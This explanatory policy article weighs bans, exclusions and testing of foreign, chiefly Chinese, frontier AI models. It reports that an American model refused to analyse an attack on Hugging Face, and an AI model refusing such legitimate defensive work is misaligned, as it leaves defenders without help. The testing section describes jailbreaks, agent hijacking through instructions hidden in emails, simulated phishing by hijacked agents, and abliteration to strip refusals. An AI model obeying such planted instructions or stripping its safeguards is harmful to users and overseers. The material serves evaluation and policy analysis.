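# Engaging with or refusing foreign frontier AI models: what a state gains and loses

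## Foreign frontier models and how they reach other countries

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the best capability any developer has reached. It is foreign to a state if its developer is under another state's jurisdiction. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all frontier models, so most governments have only foreign ones available, and the American and Chinese governments each have to decide what to do about the other's. A government can use a foreign model, test it, keep it out of government offices, outlaw it, withhold its own technology in return, or negotiate with the state behind it. How well each option works depends a good deal on how the model enters the country and who holds the files that make it up.

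### Weights, training and chips

Most frontier models are large language models. They take in text, and often images or video, and produce text, computer code or commands for other software, one short fragment (a "token") at a time. Each model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. The developer sets these numbers through training. Starting from random values, the developer feeds in enormous quantities of text, compares the network's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. In later rounds, the developer trains the model by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. After that, the weights stay the same unless somebody trains the model further.

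All this produces a set of files. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It fits on an ordinary external hard drive. DeepSeek V4, from another Chinese developer, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Fortune (2026).

Making the files takes far more hardware than storing them. Engineers measure training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, such a run would take one chip about 1,600 years, or 10,000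 chips about two months. By the same estimates, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by late October 2026. A run of that size would take 50,000 chips about two months.

Running the finished model, called inference, takes much less arithmetic per answer but a lot of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so Kimi K3's weights alone would fill about twenty of them. Many developers reduce the arithmetic with a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. Moonshot's successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). But the chips still need quick access to all the weights, because the next token may use a different part. A popular service must also answer many people at once. Scientific American's *China’s open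 AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese models, uses "open-weight" for models whose weights are free to download, use and modify. The standard definition of open-source AI is stricter because it also asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided one. A foreign government that downloads the weights can run and probe the model as much as it likes, but it cannot look up what data the model was trained on.

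### Three routes across a border

Foreign users can access a model through the developer's own service, through another company that hosts the weights, or by running a copy themselves. The same model can be available in all three ways at once.

| | Developer's own app or API | Third-party host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the user's data | The developer | The hosting company | The organisation that runs the copy |
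| Who can switch the model off | The developer, or its government | The host, or the host's government | The organisation that runs the copy, or its own government |
| Who can alter the model | The developer, at any time | The host | The organisation that runs the copy |
| What it requires of the user | An internet connection | An internet connection and a willing host | Weights, chips and skilled staff |

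On the first route, a person types into an app or website, or a company's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), a connection for other programs. The text goes to the developer's servers, which return an answer, and the user never holds the model's weights. The developer can monitor requests and update its safeguards, as the business magazine Inc. Russia points out. It can also replace the model or close an account. DeepSeek's consumer app stores its data on servers in China, under Chinese law. The developer's own government can restrict access too. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to restrict access to its Fable 5 model.

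In the second route, a company other than the developer hosts the model and sells access to it. For example, an American cloud firm might run a Chinese model on machines in Virginia, using its own copy of the weights. A hospital in Ohio that uses the service sends its records to the American firm, and the Chinese developer receives them only if the host passes them on. On the day Moonshot published K3, seven providers were already selling it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, according to Willison. A customer who loses one host can move to another with the same weights. The host can add its own filters or train the weights further, and the customer has to trust the host about which version is running.

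On this route, the licence is the original developer's only remaining means of control. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the permissive MIT licence, which let cloud companies sell the model without DeepSeek's involvement. Moonshot's licence for K3 is more restrictive. Any firm that sells model access, and whose revenue together with its affiliates exceeds 20 million US dollars over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. Every large cloud company is well above that threshold, so Moonshot could lawfully refuse the hosts that foreign businesses are most likely to use, though it is unclear whether it could enforce a refusal in a foreign court.

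Cloud companies can also host closed models under contract with the developer. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from their own data centres. The developer still has a say over the terms, and the customer cannot move the weights to a competitor.

Self-hosting removes both intermediaries. An organisation downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, or on machines it rents from a local provider and manages itself. Its data stays with it, though the owner of any rented machines may have some access, and no company abroad can turn the model off. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a guide for corporate buyers, therefore treats DeepSeek's app and its downloaded weights as two different risks, and advises most firms against the app. Self-hosting does not by itself remove anything the developer trained into the weights.

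Users can also change the model, and many do. Most open-weight developers post their models on the website Hugging Face. It held more than 170,000 models built on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey.

A model of K3.1 Pro's size needs very powerful machines, as the Austrian outlet news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes, and an organisation that cannot buy or rent them gains little from the free download. The machines need not be American, since the Chinese manufacturer Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on two of its own chip systems. Smaller models need much less hardware. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026) reports that Muse Glimmer, which the American company Meta published in August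 2026, runs on a personal computer with a single graphics card, but it is much smaller than the leading models. A poor country can therefore self-host a smaller model today but will struggle to self-host the best ones.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A downloaded model works without any connection to its developer. The developer can delete the original page and stop publishing, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's disks and does not know where most of them are. Licences usually help copies spread. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro allows anyone to redistribute the model, so a second download site can be up before the first comes down. Governments cannot recall the copies either. When China's commerce ministry proposed export licences for the most powerful Chinese models in October 2026, it left out technology that was already public, according to ChinaTalk. A state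 can still punish people within its reach for using or hosting a copy.

Downloaded weights also come without the safeguards around an online service. If a developer blocks dangerous requests with a filter on its server, anyone who downloads the model gets it without that filter. DeepSeek's release policy, published on 3 December 2026, therefore assesses a model's download and its online service separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

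Under DeepSeek's rules, a model that is weaker in an area than the strongest open-weight model can be released after ordinary checks. A model that equals or beats the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed systems, DeepSeek will publish its weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. Its testers examine every model being considered for download with the service's filters switched off. The Brazilian magazine Exame points out in *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) that DeepSeek could therefore approve a model for its own website and API but never offer it for download. DeepSeek has not named any model it would hold back, and it can change the rules because it wrote them itself.

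For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed cybersecurity data from the training material, so the restriction is built into the weights. According to Moonshot's own figures, reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the published model solves 81 percent of the problems in a hard cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the restriction. The difference is modest, and a capable user could try to train the missing skill back in.

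### Who builds frontier models, as of December 2026

American developers mostly keep their best models closed, while most leading Chinese developers publish theirs. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla. Estimates put open models a few months behind closed ones. *The ATOM Report* (2026) documents that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in downloads by August 2025. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, tracks the many new releases. Moonshot, for example, put K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October, three months after releasing K3.

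| Country | Developer | Recent models | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Closed for its strongest models | news.at |
| United States | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | news.at |
| United States | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | Metro Libre |
| United States | Meta | Muse Glimmer | Published; a small model | Asharq Al-Awsat |
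| China | DeepSeek | V4 | Published | Fortune |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published in November 2026 | TechNode |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen3.8, Qwen4-35B-A3B | Published in several sizes | TechNode |
| China | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Published in September 2026 | Interconnects |
| China | Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 | Published for some flagship models | Stanford HAI |
| United Arab Emirates | IFM | K2-Horizon | Published in September 2026 | Interconnects |

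The table leaves out several large companies. In China, Tencent launched its Hy4 model in November, and MiniMax launched M4 in early December. Both companies have published the weights of earlier models. ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, offers its Doubao models mainly as a service. In the United States, xAI sells access to Grok and has published the weights of older versions.

Developers elsewhere readily publish their models, but these perform some way below the frontier. K2-Horizon scored 37.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, while GLM-5.3, released the same day, scored 48.6. France's Mistral AI and India's Sarvam joined a coalition that Nvidia set up in March 2026 to build open frontier models together. A Swiss public consortium went further than any company in the table by releasing the training data and code of its national model along with the weights.

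### From R1 to Kimi K3

Two Chinese releases made foreign models a pressing question for governments. DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through problems in steps before answering, on 20 January 2025. By 27 January its app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to the encyclopedia entry *DeepSeek (chatbot)*. The first official reactions concerned the app and the data it collected. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* records that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or banned it on government devices, and that NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use it. With Kimi K3, the debate shifted to the model's weights. Moonshot unveiled the model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, the largest open-weight release up to then. Developers around the world, including in the United States, could copy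 and modify it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) describes the dispute that followed in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should ban such models. By then, blocking an app would not have affected the copies already on American machines. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

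## What it means to engage, to refuse, and to gain or lose by it

Deciding whether to ban a foreign model leaves most of a government's policy towards it open. The US Department of Commerce banned DeepSeek from its own devices, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing office, published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. These actions are consistent because keeping a model off office computers and finding out what it can do are separate decisions.

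### Four acts that come apart

Engagement with foreign models covers four acts. A state or its firms can use a model by any of the routes described above. They can supply its maker or users with chips, rented computing power, training data or models of their own. They can test it. The state can also talk with the maker's government.

A state's companies can use a foreign developer's models even when the state restricts exports to that developer. The US Commerce Department has put the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Yet the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu's models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The federal government has also used a Chinese model, from Alibaba, on a website to help the public search proposed regulations, according to a Reuters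 report in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

China's position in the summer of 2026 was just as mixed. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Beijing had approved no American model for use in China, and that American companies officially barred Chinese users. Chinese researchers still reached the models through overseas proxies. The authorities tolerated this, but later told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws. Meanwhile, the two governments were preparing a dialogue on AI.

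A government can settle different acts of engagement or refusal in separate negotiations. The White House's 2026 framework lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. Limits on the use of Chinese models were a separate dispute over access and procurement, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### From open use to withholding

Governments have a range of responses, which the table lists from mildest to strictest.

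| Response | What the government does | What stays lawful at home |
|---|---|---|
| Open use | Applies ordinary law, with no special rule for foreign models | All use |
| Guidance | Issues warnings or advice | All use |
| Conditions on entry | Admits a model only if it passes tests or its provider accepts set duties | Use of admitted models |
| Exclusion | Bars the model from government purchasing and systems | Private use |
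| Prohibition | Outlaws private use, hosting or distribution | Any exceptions, such as research |
| Withholding | Stops its own models, chips or computing services from reaching foreigners | Whatever its rules on incoming models allow |

Under open use, firms choose their own models. Oversea-Chinese Banking, a large Singapore bank, built about 30 internal tools on Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and other open models, and can switch when a better model appears, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*.

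Guidance tries to change such choices without forbidding any. In late 2026, the US Treasury and the White House science office discussed a stronger version, which would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The rule would be compulsory, but it is meant to embarrass companies into switching, so it falls between guidance and conditions on entry.

China already requires any developer that wants to offer a model to the Chinese public to first show the Cyberspace Administration of China that the model meets its content rules. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that the United States admit models on the basis of safety tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. When a model's weights are published, no seller has to apply for entry, so MacCarthy would require cloud companies and download sites to host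 only certified models. The rule would not cover copies already on private machines.

The 2026 US order against DeepSeek is an exclusion because it removes the company's products from federal civilian agencies but leaves private businesses and individuals free to use them (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees went further and called for keeping Chinese models out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure as well, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Private companies run much of that infrastructure, so the proposal lies between exclusion and prohibition.

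A prohibition can be partial. The Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs, under the same powers it used against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. Withholding instead restricts what leaves the country. It is at the strict end because it limits what foreigners can do. A state can combine it with any rule on incoming models, including open use.

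A measure can have a wider effect than its legal form suggests. Procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure could make American companies drop Chinese models without any ban, according to a source in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", although it was free to keep them. An exclusion can also spread well beyond government offices. If the Pentagon designates a company a supply chain risk, firms with government ties have to cut their own ties with that company, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026).

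### Gains and losses depend on the alternative

The gain or loss from a measure is the difference between what happens under it and what would have happened without it. A ban on a harmful model, for example, achieves little if its users move to an equally harmful one, and little is lost if they have an equally good alternative at the same price.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes a developer's decision whether to publish a model that both attackers and defenders could use. Keeping the weights private delays only people who have no other route to a similar capability. Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, λ, so the share still without one after *t* years is e^(−λt). The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39 percent of those attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still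 lack a substitute, so withholding would delay a larger share of the defenders.

The rates are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that publication is always better. Each of the four release policies in the model is best under some assumptions. Casual attackers gain almost the full capability from a release because they have few other routes to it, and nobody can reverse a release.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants governments to judge Chinese systems by what they can do, and not only by how far they trail American ones. This is compatible with measuring gains relative to the alternative. A model's capabilities determine how much harm its use causes, but how much of that harm a ban removes depends on what people would use instead.

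The answer also depends on whose gains and losses the government counts. Refusing a rival's models helps national security if it reduces the sensitive data that reaches the rival, but it can also do harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried an American closed model, which refused to analyse the attack. It then used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own machines. A ban that covered self-hosting would have removed that option when the expected substitute, the American model, had failed.

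If a state refuses Chinese models, the firms that use them mainly lose a low price. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, according to the House report summarised in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). The House committees did not calculate the cost of self-hosting, so the saving there is less clear. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that some American firms have moved work to Chinese models to save money. A ban could hurt start-ups most. Nearly half of the founders who responded to a survey cited in Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* used open-weight models in their products, though the survey came from a coalition campaigning against restrictions.

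A ban benefits the developers of competing models, who receive the higher prices that users pay after it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which face price pressure from Chinese models, privately lobbied for restrictions, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. When an American firm switches from Qwen to an American model, much of the extra money stays in the United States, but when a Kenyan firm makes the same switch, the money leaves Kenya. The same ban can therefore cost more, relative to its benefits, in a country without a frontier developer.

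Allies may gain if a ban removes a weak point from systems they share with the state that imposes it. They lose if the ban makes a model harder for them to get, or if they come under pressure to copy it.

### Calculating the net gain from a ban

A simple formula brings these quantities together:

**Net gain from a ban = use stopped × (harm avoided per unit − benefit per unit × share that substitutes fail to replace) − enforcement and retaliation costs**

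A unit can be any fixed amount of use, such as a million tokens. Harm avoided means the harm from the banned model minus any harm from whatever replaces it. App use and self-hosting carry different risks and are not equally easy to stop, so each needs its own calculation.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a country has 40 units of app use, each causing 3 units of harm, and 60 units of self-hosted use, each causing 1. Every unit of use gives the user 2 units of benefit. A ban stops 95 percent of the app use but only 40 percent of the self-hosted use.

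| | App use | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Use before the ban | 40 | 60 |
| Use stopped | 38 | 24 |
| Gain if substitutes replace 75% of the benefit | 38 × (3 − 0.5) = +95 | 24 × (1 − 0.5) = +12 |
| Gain if substitutes replace 25% of the benefit | 38 × (3 − 1.5) = +57 | 24 × (1 − 1.5) = −12 |

These gains exclude enforcement and retaliation costs. The sign changes only for self-hosting, because each self-hosted unit does less harm (1) than it is worth to the user (2). Stopping self-hosting therefore produces a net gain only if substitutes replace more than half of the benefit. Each unit of app use does more harm (3) than it is worth (2), so stopping it would produce a net gain of 38 even with no substitutes.

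The share of use that a ban stops changes the size of the gain or loss but never turns one into the other. When substitutes are poor, stricter enforcement of the ban on self-hosting would increase the loss. If the ban stopped 80 percent of self-hosting instead of 40, the loss would double from 12 to 24.

When substitutes are poor, a state gains 45 from banning both the app and self-hosting, before other losses are counted, and 57 from banning the app alone. If enforcement and retaliation bring losses of 50, the state loses 5 overall from the wider ban. Leaving self-hosting legal also lets some app users switch to a copy of the same model on their own machines. They would keep nearly all the benefit and the harm would fall from 3 to 1, which in this example is better than pushing them to a poor substitute.

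If users found adequate substitutes at the rate Commey assumes for defenders, half of them would have one after about a year, and the ban on self-hosting would then break even.

It is hard to measure how much open-weight models are used and how much of that use a ban would stop. Uren reports that 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. But OpenRouter has no record of models that companies run privately, and that use would be the hardest for a ban to stop. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese account of Mozilla's survey, offers some evidence on the second question, reporting that after at least eight jurisdictions restricted hosted services, companies banned the service internally but kept running the weights themselves. Those restrictions did not target the weights, however,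 so they don't show how many companies would defy a ban that did.

Substitutes for Chinese open models looked weak in late 2026. The House report found no American open-weight model that matched them on both price and performance. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that American developers release such models irregularly, which makes it hard for customers to plan around them. The start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. The harm from each unit of self-hosted use is probably the least certain quantity. Uren finds the House report vague about this harm because it warns of dangers that ordinary security tests might miss, and he expects such dangers in any AI system.

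### Products built on foreign weights, allies' models and secret tests

Some cases do not fit neatly into these definitions. In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind Cursor, released a coding model called Composer 2. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anysphere later disclosed building the model on Moonshot's Kimi. Anysphere is under American jurisdiction, so Composer 2 is a domestic product based on a foreign model. If it runs on American servers, its risks are much like those of any downloaded foreign model, so it counts as self-hosting in the formula.

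American rules are based on more than the developer's nationality. The DeepSeek order also covers outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" (The Legal 500, *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*, 2026). A proposed defence bill would cover "derivative models", according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Derivative models get a substantial part of their weights or training outputs from a restricted model, including through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

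Tracing a model's ancestry this way leads to odd results. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies. If he is right, K3 could count as a derivative of an American model by the same standard. A buyer would learn more about the risk by finding out who receives the data and how the model behaves when tested.

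Whether a model is foreign depends on jurisdiction, not alliance, so Claude is as foreign to Germany as Qwen is. The potential harms differ, however. Germany might worry less about espionage by an American company and more about losing access. Washington's June 2026 order restricting Fable 5 applied only to foreign nationals, but @IT explains that Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because it could not easily check nationality in real time.

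Downloaded weights offer some protection against such a cut-off. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that if the ally also starts deciding which foreign open models its partners may use, both options depend on the same government. The paper advises dependent states to keep lawfully obtained copies and the capacity to run them.

A secret test is engagement too, but few people benefit from it. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, and the results stayed inside the government for months, according to the Just Security essay on testing, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time. Only officials who saw the results could act on them, which left out any company choosing a model that February. By contrast, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute,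 came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot unveiled the model and four days before anyone could download it. Companies and other governments could read the results before deciding whether to use the weights.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts retaliation as a loss but otherwise treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, although in practice rivals adapt. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told reporters in 2025 that China was supporting open-source projects as a fallback in case it lost access to American technology. If so, American restrictions helped to produce the open models that Washington is now considering restricting. Such effects are hard to measure. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) looks for changes in model repositories within five weeks of American policy events, so it would miss a shift that takes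 years.

A ban can also leave a government with less information about foreign models. Companies that openly use a foreign model find its faults and can report them, but under a ban the remaining users have a reason to keep quiet. The OpenAI strategist Dean Ball warned, in a post quoted by The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, that heavy pressure on large cloud companies could also push start-ups towards "sketchier providers". The government would then know less about a riskier kind of use. An exception for security research, like the one in a House bill of October 2026 that would exclude Chinese models from federal use, preserves some of this information.

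The formula also assumes that each unit of use does the same harm, but the harm from dependence rises more steeply as use spreads. A country can replace a foreign supplier fairly easily if a tenth of its companies use it, but may have to accept the supplier's terms if nearly all of them do. CNAS counts such dependence among the main risks of Chinese AI. A calculation based on today's use would understate this risk if use is growing quickly.

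A measure against one model also changes how other governments and companies expect later models to be treated. Experts cited in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) say Washington has weakened its effort to sell American AI abroad by deciding on access to advanced models as it goes along. MacCarthy expects the Fable 5 order to make it harder to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models, since they could suddenly lose access to the American alternative. Publishing the evidence for a ban can limit this damage, because allies and companies can then check the reasons and judge which other models might be banned.

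## Testing foreign models

Allies and companies can check the reasons for a ban only if somebody has tested the model and published the results. CAISI in Washington and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), both government offices, have done this for several Chinese models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, describes a mandate that covers what rival countries' systems can do, how secure they are, and whether they contain backdoors. The published tests mostly measure ability and resistance to misuse, and they could easily miss behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off.

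### How a government runs a test

Anyone can obtain an open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the clearest account of how to test one, using a model that Zhipu (Z.ai) published in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it needed no permission from Z.ai, and Z.ai could not see the questions. It used a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. To rule out mistakes in the set-up, it reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method.

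A tester can reach a closed model only through the developer's service. The developer can refuse access, and its filters may block the requests the tester wants to try. CAISI measured the full abilities of three American models (Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) by using versions that the public cannot get, with the outer filters switched off. A Chinese institute would need OpenAI's help to test GPT-5.5 in the same way. Chinese models with published weights are therefore easier for Washington to examine than closed American models are for Beijing.

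Testers also have to choose tasks. Public benchmarks let anyone compare results, but the questions may have been in a model's training data, so CAISI also builds tests that it keeps private. One of them, PortBench, measures how well a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language, using hidden test cases to check the new version. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on a public software benchmark (75 percent to 87) and by 19 points on PortBench (42 to 61). The drawback of private tests is that outsiders cannot check them.

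For many tasks, the tester runs the model as an agent. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, reads the result and chooses again. CAISI runs every model in the same simple agent program with the same token budget, so no model scores higher just by working longer. A model that does best with specially designed tools may therefore score below its real ability. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models for a similar reason.

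To combine scores from different benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school exams called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and it assumes that the model solves the task with probability

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))**

CAISI fits these numbers to all the results at once and rescales them so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave that model 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. These overall scores don't show how much the gap varies by subject. DeepSeek's model scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, close to GPT-5.5, but 32 percent on a set of hacking puzzles, where GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent.

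Other tests measure how well a model resists misuse. One records how often the model complies with malicious requests, first asked plainly and then with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around its training. CAISI's cyber version uses 30 requests with an openly harmful purpose and tests each model with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on it.

Another test measures agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. An assistant that summarises a user's inbox might open an email with instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger. In early experiments, CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, Slack and banking settings. CAISI's newer test places attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. It uses both known attacks and new ones that an automated system keeps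 generating for the model being tested.

### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025: the original R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Three of the American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and the fourth was Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

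| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | V3.1 trailed on almost every benchmark | The best model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber |
| Cost at similar performance, 13 benchmarks | V3.1 was the reference | One model cost 35% less on average |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 agents were 12 times as likely to follow the attacker | Frontier models were the reference |
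| Malicious requests with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 responded to 94% | 8% |
| Inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | Reference |

The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details, all inside a simulation. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. The cheaper American model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

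The gap in ability was much smaller outside software and hacking. In a table CAISI published that December, V3.1 scored 89.0 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and the best American model scored 90.2. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the scores were 40.0 and 73.5. On ability alone, a ministry would have lost little by choosing DeepSeek to answer staff questions, but it had a strong reason not to use it for an agent that reads outside email.

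CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The model agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English test would have missed most of this agreement, so a government whose people will use a model in Chinese, as in Singapore or Taiwan, cannot rely on English-language results.

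### DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's results for later models were less one-sided. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In its own report, DeepSeek had rated the model as equal to American models that were only two months old. The two assessments differed mainly because CAISI used benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out, including a non-public test of abstract reasoning on which V4 Pro scored 46 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 63 percent.

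The cost result, however, had reversed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. The difference depends on the type of task because DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input text, but less for output and much less for text the service had recently processed.

GLM-5.2 also did much better on security than the DeepSeek models of 2025. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. It resisted the automated attacker for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as American closed models. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

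GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it in developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. CAISI says this was because the tasks did not sound malicious. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. Its refusals offer limited protection anyway, because a person with the weights can remove them by further training or by editing the weights directly, a technique called abliteration.

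CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, but the model's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tasks. One was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven.

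On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to exploit the flaws, but it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

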